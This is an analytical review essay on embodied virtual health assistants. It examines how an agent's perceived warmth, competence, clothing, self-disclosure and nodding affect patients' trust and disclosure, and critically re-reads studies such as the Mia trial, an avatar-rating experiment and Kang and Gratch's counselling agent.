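# Trust in embodied virtual health assistants: how warmth and competence affect what patients disclose

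## Virtual health assistants, and what warmth, competence, trust and disclosure mean

A virtual health assistant is a computer program that asks people about their health or gives them health information or advice. Some of these programs speak through a character on a screen, with a face, a voice and often a white coat. Health services that try such characters hope patients will trust the character and so answer questions about pain, mood, drinking or sex more fully than they would on a form. Whether patients do may depend on how friendly or capable the character seems, or on things that have little to do with the character.

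A German outpatient rehabilitation clinic has tried a virtual health assistant. The patient sits alone in a room with two tablets and a wireless bell. One tablet shows a health questionnaire, and the other shows an animated woman in clinical dress, with a name tag and the clinic's logo. A female voice begins, "Hello, I'm Mia, your speech assistant." It reads out each question and its possible answers, and gives some encouragement about halfway through. The patient replies by speaking or touching the screen. One question is "Does your health condition limit your sexuality?", which the patient can answer on a five-point scale or skip. If something breaks, the patient rings the bell and a researcher comes in.

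Marquardt, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal interactive assistance for inclusive collection of patient-reported outcome measures*, tested an interactive assistant called Mia in a randomised trial and analysed the results of 90 patients. Each patient completed half of a questionnaire with Mia and half without. Mia was a robot for some patients and only a voice for some others.

### The character and the questionnaire

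In its on-screen version, Mia is an embodied conversational agent, a program that talks with a user through a visible character with a face or body. People often call the character an avatar, though strictly an avatar is controlled by a human user. Chattopadhyay, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Computer-Controlled Virtual Humans in Patient-Facing Systems*, contrast such characters with "formless" agents like chatbots and smart speakers. A text chatbot can take turns with a patient and rephrase a question, but only in writing. An embodied agent adds facial expression, gaze and usually a voice. A plain form does none of this, so a patient who does not understand a question has to guess or find a nurse.

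Agents also differ in how they produce what they say. *Usability and User Experience Assessment of Health Care Conversational Agents*, a review, traces these systems from ELIZA, a rule-based program from 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist, to those that run on large language models. Mia is closer to ELIZA. Machine learning transcribes the patient's speech and works out which answer the patient meant, but rules run the dialogue and the replies come from templates. Mia is therefore a scripted agent, meaning that its designers fixed its questions and replies in advance. In a language-model-driven assistant, a large language model generates the replies during the conversation. Most of the experiments on disclosure used scripted agents.

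The questionnaire on the tablet is a patient-reported outcome measure, a standard form on which patients rate their own health, symptoms and functioning. Mia's covered pain, fatigue, sleep, anxiety and depression, among other things. Clinicians use the answers to decide on treatment, and clinics use them to compare their results. Much of this information can only come from the patient. A blood test will not show how often pain keeps someone from seeing friends, so if the patient doesn't answer candidly, the clinic may never find out.

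Patients often need staff to read these forms aloud, mark their answers and explain terms. Marquardt and colleagues note that personal interviews are the gold standard in population surveys, because an interviewer can clarify questions and put people at ease. Interviewers are expensive, though, and their presence can distort the answers. Pfeifer and Bickmore, in *Designing Embodied Conversational Agents to Conduct Longitudinal Health Interviews*, credit Cassell and Miller with proposing that an on-screen character could combine the anonymity of a computer with an interviewer's ability to adjust and re-explain. But a character that is enough like a person to encourage patients may also embarrass them.

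### Why people judge a machine at all

A patient may find a program friendly or unfriendly because people tend to treat computers socially. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed experiments in which people did this "mindlessly", carrying over habits from their dealings with other people without asking whether they fitted. People applied gender stereotypes to computers and were also polite to them. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) cite the finding that people rate a computer tutor more favourably in its presence than away from it. Nass et al. call the general thesis "Computers Are Social Actors".

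The thesis attributes people's social responses to computers to habit more than belief. Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism, the sincere attribution of human qualities to a machine, cannot explain the results. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves produced the effect without a face, using a simple text terminal. People with dominant personalities disliked a computer that used passive wording, and passive people disliked one that used dominant wording. If that is right, patients will also form some social impression of a chatbot from its words, and an on-screen character will add to that impression.

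People respond socially to machines, but less fully than to someone they believe is human. In another laboratory experiment, participants held a text conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person in the next room was writing. Those participants did many more of the things people do to establish a relationship. Researchers call the feeling of being with another social being social presence, and much of the debate about disclosure is over whether more social presence helps.

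### Warmth and competence

The terms "warmth" and "competence" come from the stereotype content model, which the social psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu proposed in 2002 to explain how people form impressions of social groups. Later research has also supported the model for impressions of individuals. Warmth is the perceived friendliness and good intentions of another person or agent, and competence is the perceived ability to act on their intentions. According to the model, someone who meets a stranger first judges whether the stranger means to help or harm, and then whether the stranger is able to do so. People judge warmth first because a stranger's abilities are less urgent to assess if the stranger means no harm.

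People can rate someone high on warmth but low on competence, or the reverse. In American surveys, people tended to see the elderly as warm but not very competent, and the rich as competent but not very warm. Status is the main cue to competence, and a review across several countries found an average correlation of 0.9 between the two. A white coat is a status cue, and Mia's designers wanted Mia to seem both warm and competent. *Multimodal Assistance in Rehabilitation* (2026), which covers the same project, describes their choice of "a warm, friendly, and competent appearance in professional attire".

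Ratings of warmth and competence affect each other when people make comparisons. In a 2005 experiment, participants who read that one group was high in warmth or competence rated a second group higher on the other dimension. Studies in which each participant rates several characters therefore call for some caution, because part of any trade-off between the friendly character and the expert one could come from comparing them.

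It is also unclear what "good intentions" can mean for a scripted agent, which has none. A patient can presumably rate Mia as warm without supposing that Mia wants anything. The rating then describes Mia's manner, and any intentions behind it belong to the clinic and the designers.

### Trust and its three grounds

Researchers often treat warmth and competence as the basis of trust. The usual definition of trust comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), and *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024) applies it to doctors. Under this definition, to trust people is to accept being vulnerable to what they do because one expects them to do something that matters to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control them. A patient who reports heavy drinking to a clinic is vulnerable in this sense. Trust differs from trustworthiness,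 which is whether the other party deserves to be trusted.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman based trust on ability, benevolence and integrity. Zondag and colleagues define these for doctors roughly as follows. Ability, which they call competence, means being capable, effective and professional. Benevolence means caring about the patient's personal and health interests. Integrity means being honest and handling sensitive information carefully and in confidence.

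Ability corresponds to competence in the stereotype content model, and benevolence corresponds to warmth. Integrity is harder to place. Colin Leach, Naomi Ellemers and Manuela Barreto objected in 2007 that "warmth" combined sociability and morality, which they thought should be separate, but Fiske and two co-authors replied in 2015 that warmth should cover both. On this broad reading, seeming honest is partly what makes a character warm. Confidentiality still doesn't fit, because whether a patient's answers stay private depends on the clinic, the software and the law, and a character's face is poor evidence about any of them. In Mia's case, a computer on site processed the patient's speech, while a Microsoft cloud service generated the voice. A patient could find Mia kind and capable and still be unsure who would read their answers.

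The three grounds are also harder to separate in data than in theory. When Zondag and colleagues analysed trust ratings from 398 Dutch patients, the items for each ground were consistent enough to be scored separately. But after they dropped three problematic items, a factor analysis, which identifies clusters among the answers, found only one factor. The patients may have been reporting one general feeling about the doctor. Anyone who claims to show which ground of trust matters most has to deal with this problem.

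*Multimodal Assistance in Rehabilitation* defines trust as patients' willingness to disclose personal health data to the agents. Under that definition, researchers cannot test whether trust leads to disclosure. The project's own results are a reason to define trust and disclosure separately. Patients at the outpatient clinic rated the tablet alone as more trustworthy than the tablet with an assistant, but Marquardt and colleagues found that patients at the same clinic answered about 99% of the compulsory questions with or without the assistant.

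### Five measures of disclosure

Disclosure means revealing personal information, and researchers measure it in several ways that are not interchangeable.

- Stated willingness is what people say they would share, or how comfortable they say they felt sharing it. Ashrafi, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels*, who had 47 people rate six avatars, used the item "I felt comfortable sharing my personal information with David", David being one of the avatars. The measure is cheap, but people do not always act as they say.
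- Refused items are the questions a person skips. This is behaviour, which is an advantage. It picks up little when almost everyone answers almost everything, as in the Mia trial, and a box that someone ticked may still be the wrong box.
- Length of answers is a count of the words or details that people give in reply to an open question. It has no use on a tick-box questionnaire, and people can talk at length in order to avoid a subject.
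- Socially desirable responding is over-reporting what looks good and under-reporting what looks bad. Researchers can look for it by assigning people at random to different interviewers or formats and comparing the answers. If one group admits to more drinking, they usually take that group to be the more honest one. That is an assumption, though often a reasonable one.
- Agreement with a clinical record is the match between an answer and a medical chart, a laboratory test or a sensor. It comes closest to a check on the truth, but only for facts that someone or something other than the patient has recorded.

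Social desirability can also affect who stays in a study. Northeastern University's *How to keep them coming back for more* describes a comparison of a text interface with an on-screen character. Drinkers were more likely than non-drinkers to keep using the text interface, and non-drinkers were more likely to keep using the character. Perhaps the drinkers felt, without quite noticing it, that the character was judging them. If so, researchers who look only at the answers they receive will miss the people who left before answering.

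Two of the measures gave opposite results in a small experiment by Pfeifer and Bickmore. For 12 weeks, 25 people used an exercise program at home with an animated counsellor. After each session they could choose to report how many minutes they had walked. For the first six weeks, one group reported to the counsellor and the other used a web form, and everyone wore a pedometer. People using the form reported on 95% of the days they used the system, compared with 74% for people reporting to the counsellor. But the minutes reported to the counsellor matched the pedometer readings more closely, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.50 for the form.

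In the first six weeks, the group using the character reported less often but more accurately than the group using the form. The groups then swapped, and the people who had started with the character still reported less often (69% of days against 91%) and still matched their pedometers better (0.84 against 0.56), even though they were now using the form. With 12 or 13 people in a group, chance may have put the careful reporters together, though a habit from the first weeks could also have persisted. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about characters, but it does show that which group disclosed more can depend on whether one counts the reports or checks their accuracy.

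### What patients withhold, and why

These questions matter more because many patients have withheld information their clinicians needed. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, asked 4,510 American adults, in two online surveys, whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. In the younger sample, whose average age was 36, 81% had, compared with 61% in a sample of people aged 50 and over. People most often withheld that they disagreed with the clinician's recommendation (46% of the younger sample and 31% of the older), followed by not having understood the instructions (32% and 24%). Fewer had concealed taking someone else's prescription medicine (14% and 9%), but this can lead a clinician to prescribe a drug that interacts badly with it. People in worse health were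 somewhat more likely to have withheld something.

AJMC's *Most Patients Have Held Back the Truth From Doctors, JAMA Results Show* reports a commentary in which Elstein pointed out that asking whether patients have "ever" withheld information could overstate the problem. Levy and colleagues thought their survey more likely understated it, because people who hide things from doctors may not admit it in a survey either.

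They also asked people why they withheld information. The percentages here are shares of withheld items, not of patients, and people could give several reasons for each item.

| Reason for withholding | Younger sample | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want judgement or a lecture | 82% | 64% |
| Did not want to hear how harmful the behaviour is | 76% | 61% |
| Felt embarrassed | 61% | 50% |
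| Did not want to seem a difficult patient | 51% | 38% |
| Did not want it in the medical record | 35% | 31% |
| Did not think the clinician could help | 28% | 29% |
| Wanted the clinician to like them | 21% | 16% |
| Did not want the clinician to tell family | 13% | 13% |

Fear of judgement is the most common reason in the table, narrowly ahead of not wanting to hear how harmful the behaviour is. This seems to support having a machine ask the questions. Elstein similarly suggested that an "impersonal survey instrument" might be a first step towards a remedy, since people had admitted all this online. However, the table does not allow a fair comparison of explanations. Levy and colleagues offered the option about judgement only for health behaviours such as diet and exercise, and none of the thirteen reasons they report mentions a cold or unfriendly clinician, so the table is little help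 in judging whether warmth matters. People may also have come up with their reasons afterwards. All the reasons concern human clinicians, and a character on a screen might remove only some of them.

Researchers disagree about what leads patients to disclose more to a virtual health assistant. Some think competence matters most, because patients will tell more to a character that seems able to use what they say. Others put warmth first, and expect a friendly manner and rapport, meaning mutual attention and ease, to help people overcome their embarrassment. A third view is that people admit things to a machine because no person is there to judge them, however the machine looks or sounds. A fourth is that patients decide what to reveal based on who will read it and what that reader might do, rather than on the character itself.

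## The view that patients share more with an agent that looks competent

Those who think competence matters most see disclosure as a step towards getting help, so they expect patients to say more to an agent that seems able to use the answers. A patient tells a physiotherapist where it hurts so that the physiotherapist can treat the pain, and would probably not tell a stranger on a train, however friendly.

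The argument explains why people put up with embarrassing questions. Mia's question about sexuality is reasonable from a rehabilitation clinic, which may be able to help, but would be offensive from an online shop. The argument also fits the survey by Levy and colleagues, in which some people had withheld information because they doubted that the clinician could help.

Something similar may happen with chatbots. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of the health information that users leave in ChatGPT's logs and memory, cites earlier research on a "Trust-your-doctor heuristic", in which users come to treat a chatbot like a licensed medical professional. If people confide in a text chatbot because they partly see it as a doctor, they might confide more in an embodied agent with a white coat and a title.

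Levy's respondents had withheld things from real clinicians, who are mostly competent and look it, so competence isn't enough to ensure disclosure. It may still help, though. The survey did not compare clinicians who seemed more and less capable, and patients might have hidden even more from someone who seemed not to know what they were doing. The view depends on the claims that a character's appearance changes how competent it seems and that people disclose more to a character that seems more competent. There is good evidence for the first claim and very little for the second.

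### Six avatars and a health questionnaire

The experiment that seems to support the view most directly is by Ashrafi and colleagues, who had 47 people rate six avatars. They recruited 28 men, 18 women and one non-binary person, aged 18 to 45 with an average age of 27, through university platforms in Berlin and Lippstadt. The participants had not come to a clinic for help, and nobody was going to treat them on the basis of their answers. This limits how well the experiment tests the view, according to which people answer because their answers have a use.

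Each participant sat in front of two monitors. The left one showed an avatar in a cosy wooden hut with couches and plants. The right one showed 30 questions about general health and physical function from PROMIS, a standard set of patient-reported measures. Each avatar read out five questions, pausing for five seconds after each. The participant answered on the right monitor and then rated that avatar. The avatars appeared in random order. An examiner stayed in the room to help if needed, but did not look at the answers.

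Two of the avatars were doctors, a woman and a man, with medical clothes and "Dr." before their names. Another woman and man wore casual clothes. The fifth avatar was a woman dressed as a goth, and the sixth was a beaver with a man's voice. Participants used a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("absolutely") to answer one question on each of six qualities: how good the interaction felt, how comfortable they were sharing personal information, the avatar's warmth, competence and attractiveness, and whether they felt a human-like connection. At the end they chose the avatar they would most like for this kind of questionnaire.

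Participants rated the two doctors as the most competent, with averages of 3.94 and 3.87. David, the man in casual clothes, averaged 3.13. Of the 44 people whose choices Ashrafi and colleagues counted, almost two-thirds chose a doctor (15 the woman and 13 the man). Eight chose the casually dressed woman and six chose David. Nobody chose the goth. Ashrafi and colleagues thought this was because she did not fit a medical setting, but two people chose the beaver, which hardly fitted one either.

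They concluded that "competence was the most critical factor in avatar selection".

### Why a high rating is not a measure of influence

This conclusion comes from people's ratings of their favourite avatar. On average, they gave it 4.02 for competence, 3.51 for warmth, 3.49 for attractiveness and 3.23 for human-likeness. Ashrafi and colleagues ranked the importance of the qualities in that order.

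But the average rating of a chosen avatar doesn't show why people chose it. If participants had also rated how clearly they could see each avatar, every avatar might have scored 4.8. Visibility would then have had the highest average rating of any quality but no influence on the choice. To find out what mattered, one has to compare the avatars people chose with the ones they didn't.

A rough comparison is possible, because Ashrafi and colleagues published the full set of ratings for David.

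| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Chosen favourite | David | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 3.13 | 0.89 |
| Warmth | 3.51 | 2.91 | 0.60 |
| Good interaction | 3.98 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Comfort with sharing | 3.98 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Human-likeness | 3.23 | 2.89 | 0.34 |
| Attractiveness | 3.49 | 3.36 | 0.13 |

Competence shows the largest gap, which is better evidence for the view than the 4.02 was, but still not good evidence. The participants as a group, including those who preferred someone else, rated the doctors about 0.8 higher than David on competence. Since 28 of the 44 chose a doctor, the favourite would have scored high on competence whatever their reasons for choosing. Even if they had all chosen by voice, much of the gap would remain. Participants did care about voices. Most of those who commented on the artificial ones disliked them, though one person found a robot-like voice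 competent. David is also only one of the avatars that people passed over, and six people chose him.

A better analysis would use each participant's ratings of all six avatars to find which quality best predicted their choice when the others were held equal. For disclosure, it would check whether participants felt more comfortable sharing information with the avatars they had rated as more competent. Ashrafi and colleagues collected the ratings needed for both analyses but report neither analysis. Their claim that human-likeness had little effect on disclosure of health data has the same weakness, because it rests on a low average.

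Their analysis of clothing is closer to a proper test, because the researchers chose what each avatar wore. They compared the two doctors with the two avatars in casual clothes. Clothing had a large effect on competence ratings (partial eta squared = 0.358). It accounted for roughly 36% of the variation left after removing the effects of gender and of some participants' tendency to rate everyone high or low. It had a smaller effect on attractiveness ratings (0.105), which were higher for the casual avatars.

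Comfort with sharing was one of the six ratings in the same analysis, and Ashrafi and colleagues report that clothing had no significant effect on it. Medical dress made the avatars seem much more competent but did not make people detectably more comfortable telling them things. If perceived competence were the main influence on comfort with sharing, one would expect such a large difference in competence to raise comfort at least somewhat.

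Competence may still have an effect, since a study of 47 people can easily miss a small one. The doctors also differed from the casual pair in title and face as well as clothes, with only one avatar for each combination of gender and clothing. Comfort with sharing is only stated willingness, and someone can prefer the doctor without telling it more than they would tell the beaver. Participants typed their answers on a separate screen and were free to skip questions, but Ashrafi and colleagues do not compare what people answered or skipped with each avatar.

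### Gender and the white coat

Clothing affected competence ratings more for the male avatars than for the female ones, and this interaction between gender and clothing was significant (partial eta squared = 0.112). The two doctors' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.537), but the two casual avatars' ratings did (p = 0.025). Since clothing made more difference for the men, David must have been the lower-rated casual avatar.

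Ashrafi and colleagues explain this by gender stereotypes, and write that the professional man received higher competence ratings. His ratings were higher than those of David, the man without a coat, but not significantly higher than the female doctor's. The result therefore does not show that people thought the male doctor more capable than the female doctor. It could equally be that people rated David lower because he wore no coat.

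Participants rated the female doctor as less warm than the casual woman (p = 0.045). Ashrafi and colleagues suggest that people find a professional woman less pleasant because she does not match the social image of women. This is plausible, given similar problems among human doctors. Medical Economics' *Patients still trust white coats, but gender bias lingers* (2025) reports on a review of research showing that people hold female doctors to different expectations about dress and sometimes don't realise that they are doctors. However, clothing did not affect warmth significantly differently for men and women (p = 0.074). The study also used only one face for each combination of gender and clothing, so the casual woman may simply have had the friendlier face.

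Men and women may also have chosen differently, though neither of the following patterns was statistically significant. About two-thirds of each chose an avatar of the opposite gender. Men chose a professional avatar four times out of five, and women about half the time. Ashrafi and colleagues suggest that men favoured female avatars because people associate women with warmth. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that competence decided the choice, and with the fact that the most popular avatar was a woman who seemed less warm when dressed as a doctor.

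### Credibility at a sleep clinic

A larger study asked real patients about things that people often hide. *Trust and acceptance of a virtual psychiatric interview* (Philip, Dupuy and colleagues, 2020) analysed interviews with 318 outpatients at a sleep clinic in Bordeaux. The interviewer was a virtual medical agent, an animated woman on a tablet who spoke with a recorded human voice. The agent asked 179 of the patients about symptoms of depression and the other 139 about smoking and drinking. It followed a fixed scenario that branched according to the patient's answers and included some small talk to make it seem well-meaning.

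Afterwards the patients rated the agent's credibility and benevolence, as well as how usable and satisfying the system was. When asked whether they would be willing to interact with the agent again, 57% said yes. Of the four ratings, credibility best distinguished these patients from the rest. Philip and colleagues define it as the belief that the agent has the ability and expertise for the task. Its area under the curve was 0.875, which means that a randomly chosen willing patient would have given a higher credibility rating than a randomly chosen unwilling one about 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

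This result supports competence less strongly than it appears to, because only one of the three credibility questions was about whether the agent seemed competent. The other two were about whether the patient would agree to be cared for by the agent, one in hospital and the other at home. A patient who would accept the agent's care at home will almost certainly be willing to talk to it again, so the figure is high partly because patients were asked nearly the same thing twice.

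The questions on benevolence asked whether the agent had understood the patient's answers, whether its questions were clear, and whether the interview was pleasant. None asked about the agent's intentions, and misunderstanding an answer seems more like a failure of competence than of goodwill. Also, 68% of the patients gave benevolence the top rating, which left little room to distinguish one patient from another. The study therefore can't show whether competence matters more than warmth, even for willingness to return. It also doesn't address disclosure, since a patient who is willing to return could still understate their drinking.

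Older patients found the system easier to use and were more satisfied with it, and patients with less education were also more satisfied. These relationships were weak, with the largest correlation about 0.18, or roughly 3% of the variation in satisfaction. But the less educated patients were less willing to interact with the agent again. The evidence for this is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.005 suggests, because the test statistic beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. So a patient's satisfaction with the agent does not reliably predict whether the patient will come back.

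Ratings of credibility and benevolence, however, did not differ detectably by age, gender or education. Nor did they differ between the two interviews, yet patients were less willing to return after the interview about depression than after the one about smoking and drinking. Philip and colleagues suggest that the design of the interviews may explain this. The questions about addiction were short and structured, while the ones about depression were looser, and patients found that interview harder to use. If this is right, patients can find two agents equally credible but be less willing to talk to one of them again because of how the conversation goes.

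### Clothes, roles and topics

Other experiments leave little doubt that designers can make a character look more competent. *Looking the Part* (Parmar, Olafsson and colleagues, 2018) reports two studies that varied the clothes and surroundings of a virtual health counsellor. People found counsellors dressed for the role more professional, trustworthy and reassuring, and more persuasive about medical decisions. Clothes had a larger effect than surroundings. *Key changes to improve social presence of a virtual health assistant* reports that women who tried a virtual assistant for colorectal cancer screening saw it as more expert when designers gave it a white coat and a name badge, among other changes. In *The Impact of Avatar Appearance on the Persuasiveness of a Short Video*, people aged 18 to 59 found avatars in white coats more persuasive about physical activity than avatars in hoodies.

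A small experiment found no such effect. Zalake, Woodward and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Impact of Virtual Human's Appearance on Users' Trust Levels*, showed 12 adults a video of a virtual human in either a lab coat or an ordinary shirt. The two groups did not differ in how much they trusted the character or how long they looked at its face. With so few people, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference, so it is weak evidence against the other findings.

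Most of this research is about persuasion, not disclosure. Patients have to believe that an agent is knowledgeable to follow its advice, but to admit something they also have to accept whatever the listener will think and do. A character in a white coat may convince a patient that cancer screening matters, yet the patient may not want to tell it about having skipped screening for ten years. Patients often hide things from clinicians to avoid a lecture, and they may well expect one from an agent that looks like an authority.

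A character shown as a professional also has an apparent age and gender. ter Stal, Tabak and colleagues (2019) showed 155 people eight still images of health coaches, who were young or old, male or female, and either experts or peers. Age, gender and role all affected how people saw the coaches and how likely they said they were to follow the coaches' advice. People tended to prefer the young women to the old men, and to prefer coaches of their own age and gender. But they saw the older and male coaches as having more authority, so a designer who thinks only about making the character look competent would probably not choose a young woman.

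These differences may not last beyond the first look. ter Stal, Broekhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Embodied Conversational Agent Appearance for Health Assessment of Older Adults*, took the extremes from the earlier study, a young woman called Sylvia and an older man called Egbert, and had each of them take 20 older adults through part of a health assessment, with questions about physical and social functioning, memory and nutrition. Both agents were peers rather than experts, and both communicated only in writing. Participants rated them on 16 points, including expertise, reliability, trustworthiness and friendliness. The only significant difference was that they rated Egbert as having more authority, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16.

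Most of the participants had no preference, and some did not remember that there had been two agents. One woman said of her agent, "I barely know her." The study was too small to rule out modest differences, and it didn't compare an expert with a peer, so it can't show whether the effect of a doctor's coat would have lasted longer than that of Egbert's beard. Participants complained far more about the content and wording of the questions than about the agents, and most thought the agents added nothing to the app.

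A larger experiment suggests that the important factor may be whether an agent's appearance suits the topic. In *Optimizing appreciation and persuasion of embodied conversational agents for health behavior change*, Kramer, van Velsen and colleagues (2023) tested three agents with three health topics in an online experiment with 732 older adults. When an agent's appearance matched the topic, people found it more persuasive and were more inclined to use it, but they did not rate its personal characteristics any higher.

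This finding partly supports the argument from purpose, since people who want help with a particular problem could reasonably prefer a character who seems right for that problem over one who seems impressive in general. It gives less support to the idea that perceived competence explains the preference, because the match made people more willing to use the agent without improving their ratings of it. Perhaps they found a mismatched agent odd, as Ashrafi's participants may have found the goth.

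### Looking competent and being useful

Few studies have measured whether people disclose more to someone who looks competent, and the only direct test used human therapists. *Formality in psychotherapy* describes an experiment that Stillman and Resnick published in 1972, in which 50 male students each talked for 20 minutes with one of five male trainee therapists. The therapist's clothing had no significant effect on how much the students disclosed. Other experiments from the same literature found that people see formally dressed therapists as more expert. Together, these results closely resemble those of Ashrafi and colleagues, with clothes affecting perceived expertise but not disclosure. However, Stillman and Resnick studied only young men talking to young men, half a century ago, and students in an experiment have less reason than patients to care whether a therapist can help them.

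The scoping review *Improving User Experience of Virtual Health Assistants* reports that experiments on the design of these assistants have most often measured the assistant's perceived personality, users' satisfaction, their relationship with the assistant, and whether they intend to use it. Researchers have therefore learned much more about which characters people like than about what people tell them.

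Looking competent can also backfire if the agent then behaves incompetently. The review *From robots to chatbots* describes an experiment in which people had a supportive conversation with a chatbot. People judged a chatbot presented as an expert more harshly when it gave generic replies, while one without the label got credit for responding well. This matters for scripted agents because most of what they say is generic. A doctor's coat leads patients to expect that the character understands their answers, and they soon notice that it doesn't if it replies "thank you" to everything. Even when a doctor persona does well, its manner may be part of the reason. In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, people trusted the polite doctor most.

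Patients who use an agent for months have more chances to notice such failures. The University of Twente's *Look who's talking*, a summary of Silke ter Stal's doctoral thesis, describes a four-month trial in which people with both lung disease and heart failure used an app with an animated agent at home. Their view of the agent's character did not change, but after three weeks they were less likely to follow its advice because they found its messages impersonal and its feedback inappropriate. Ter Stal still recommends using appearance to convey expertise, though she rates the evidence on clothing as preliminary. Her advice may be sound for getting patients to start using an app, provided the designers follow legal limits on presenting software as a doctor.

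It is also unclear whether the character has to be competent, or only the clinicians. Mia reads out questions, and clinicians use the answers. A patient who knows this has a reason to answer fully even if Mia doesn't seem very competent. An experiment could separate the effects of the character's competence and the clinic's by keeping the character the same and changing what patients believe the clinic can do with their answers. Neither Ashrafi and colleagues nor Philip and colleagues tried this.

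## The view that warmth and rapport lead people to disclose

Someone with an embarrassing problem may not talk about it even if they know it would help. Those who put warmth first think such a person needs a listener who seems to care. Many people in Levy's survey had withheld things because they feared a lecture or felt embarrassed. If a patient makes a small admission and the listener responds kindly, the patient has some evidence that a larger one would be safe.

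The view draws on social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. According to the theory, people weigh the risks of revealing something against the benefits. They start with harmless facts, such as where they grew up, and move towards fears and regrets as they come to trust each other. This usually requires both people to reveal something.

A program that seems warm could lead people to disclose even though it can't care about them. If Nass and Moon are right that people apply their social habits to computers without thinking, people may also apply the habit of confiding. Researchers have tried to trigger this habit by having a computer reveal something about itself, giving an agent the manner of a good listener, and building a relationship over several conversations.

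### Giving something back

People who hear something personal tend to reply with something personal. They may feel obliged to, they may be following a norm of conversation, or they may take the other person's openness as a sign of trust. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested whether a computer could produce the same response. The computer interviewed people by text, with no face or voice, and its questions became gradually more intimate. People gave more intimate answers when the computer first gave some information about itself, even though this information was hardly personal and covered such things as its performance as a machine.

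Moon also found that people were more likely to reveal intimate things when the questions led up to them gradually. A clinic could use this finding without a virtual character, for example by asking patients about their sleep before asking about sex.

Ravichander and Black (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Self-Disclosure in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, looked for reciprocity among people chatting with a bot on Amazon's Alexa devices. The bot talked about films and television, and made up stories about its day. Over three days, they randomly assigned 1,507 users to either a version that told personal stories from the start or one that talked about itself only later, and on superficial topics. In the 319 conversations that users rated, they volunteered something about themselves in 24.3% of turns after the bot did, compared with 10.5% of turns after it did not.

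The bot's questions may explain part of the gap. After describing its weekend, a bot can ask "What about you?", and that question may prompt the user's story more than the bot's own story does. Comparing the two versions of the bot avoids this problem because users were assigned to them at random, but the comparison measures disclosure only indirectly. Users of the early-disclosing version used more first-person pronouns and more nouns, although their turns were not reliably longer (4.4 words against 4.0). Ravichander and Black found a similar gap across all 1,507 conversations, but they relied on a classifier that labelled users' turns partly by whether the bot had just disclosed something.

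They also didn't count direct answers to questions as disclosure, since these were not strictly voluntary. Clinics mostly want direct answers. Reciprocity might therefore encourage disclosure more in an open conversation about someone's health than in a questionnaire like Mia's, where the patient picks a point on a scale.

### Nodding at the right moment

Jonathan Gratch and colleagues at the University of Southern California built an on-screen character called the Rapport Agent to imitate a good listener. It tracks a speaker's voice and upper-body movements and responds by nodding or shifting its posture, without needing to understand what the speaker is saying. In an earlier experiment, people told the agent longer stories when it gave this feedback, whether they thought they were talking to a program or to a character controlled by a person.

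Kang and Gratch (2014), in *Exploring users' social responses to computer counseling interviewers' behavior*, tested nodding together with reciprocal self-disclosure. They recruited 171 adults in Los Angeles for a simulated counselling interview of ten questions, which began with the participant's age and ended with the last time the participant was sexually aroused. A third of the participants saw an agent that nodded, a third saw one that blinked and moved but never nodded, and a third only heard a voice. The interviewer revealed something about itself before each of the ten questions, before each of the first three, or not at all. It spoke as a program, with no invented human past. For example, before asking what participants felt most guilty about, it said that it sometimes crashed.

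Two coders, who did not know which interviewer each participant had met, rated the intimacy of everything the participants said. Biographical facts counted as low intimacy, attitudes and desires as medium, and fears and other things people are reluctant to share as high. The average score for medium intimacy was highest, at 49, when the interviewer both nodded and revealed something before every question. It was 28 when the interviewer revealed as much without nodding, and the published averages imply a score of about 23 when the interviewer was only a voice.

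Nodding alone doesn't seem to have had much effect. The same averages imply that the other two groups with a nodding agent scored about 26, slightly below the 27 for people who heard only a voice. Self-disclosure alone didn't clearly help either. People averaged 33 with interviewers that revealed something every time and 29 with those that revealed nothing, a difference small enough to be chance. The main result therefore depends on one group of 19 people.

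The results also don't fit well with Moon's. Among people who heard only a voice, those whose interviewer revealed nothing scored highest, averaging 33. Kang and Gratch suggest that people expect a life story only from something that looks human. But Moon's computer didn't look human, and people still responded to what it revealed.

Neither nodding nor self-disclosure changed how many words people spoke or how much highly intimate information they shared. The lack of effect on highly intimate information is a serious limitation for a health service, because a patient's shame about drinking would presumably fall into that category, whereas a statement such as "I like to go shopping" counts as medium intimacy.

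The participants' ratings don't explain why they disclosed more to the agent that nodded and talked about itself. They rated the interviewer that revealed nothing about itself as more likable than the one that revealed the most, and they didn't report more rapport when the agent nodded. Participants whose agent nodded rated their answers as less personal (6.2 out of 8) than those whose agent didn't (6.9), although the coders found more medium-intimacy disclosure in the nodding group's answers. The embarrassment ratings do fit the theory, since participants felt less embarrassed when the interviewer had revealed things about itself (2.5 out of 8) than when it had revealed nothing (3.2).

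Kang and Gratch trust the coders over the ratings because the coders judged what people actually said. This seems right, but it means that the extra disclosure did not come from people liking the interviewer more.

### A relationship over several conversations

Timothy Bickmore, a computer scientist, uses the term "relational agents" for programs that try to build a lasting relationship with their users. Their methods include making small talk and referring back to earlier conversations. Cox (2024), in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, credits Bickmore and colleagues with finding that small talk increased rapport and self-disclosure.

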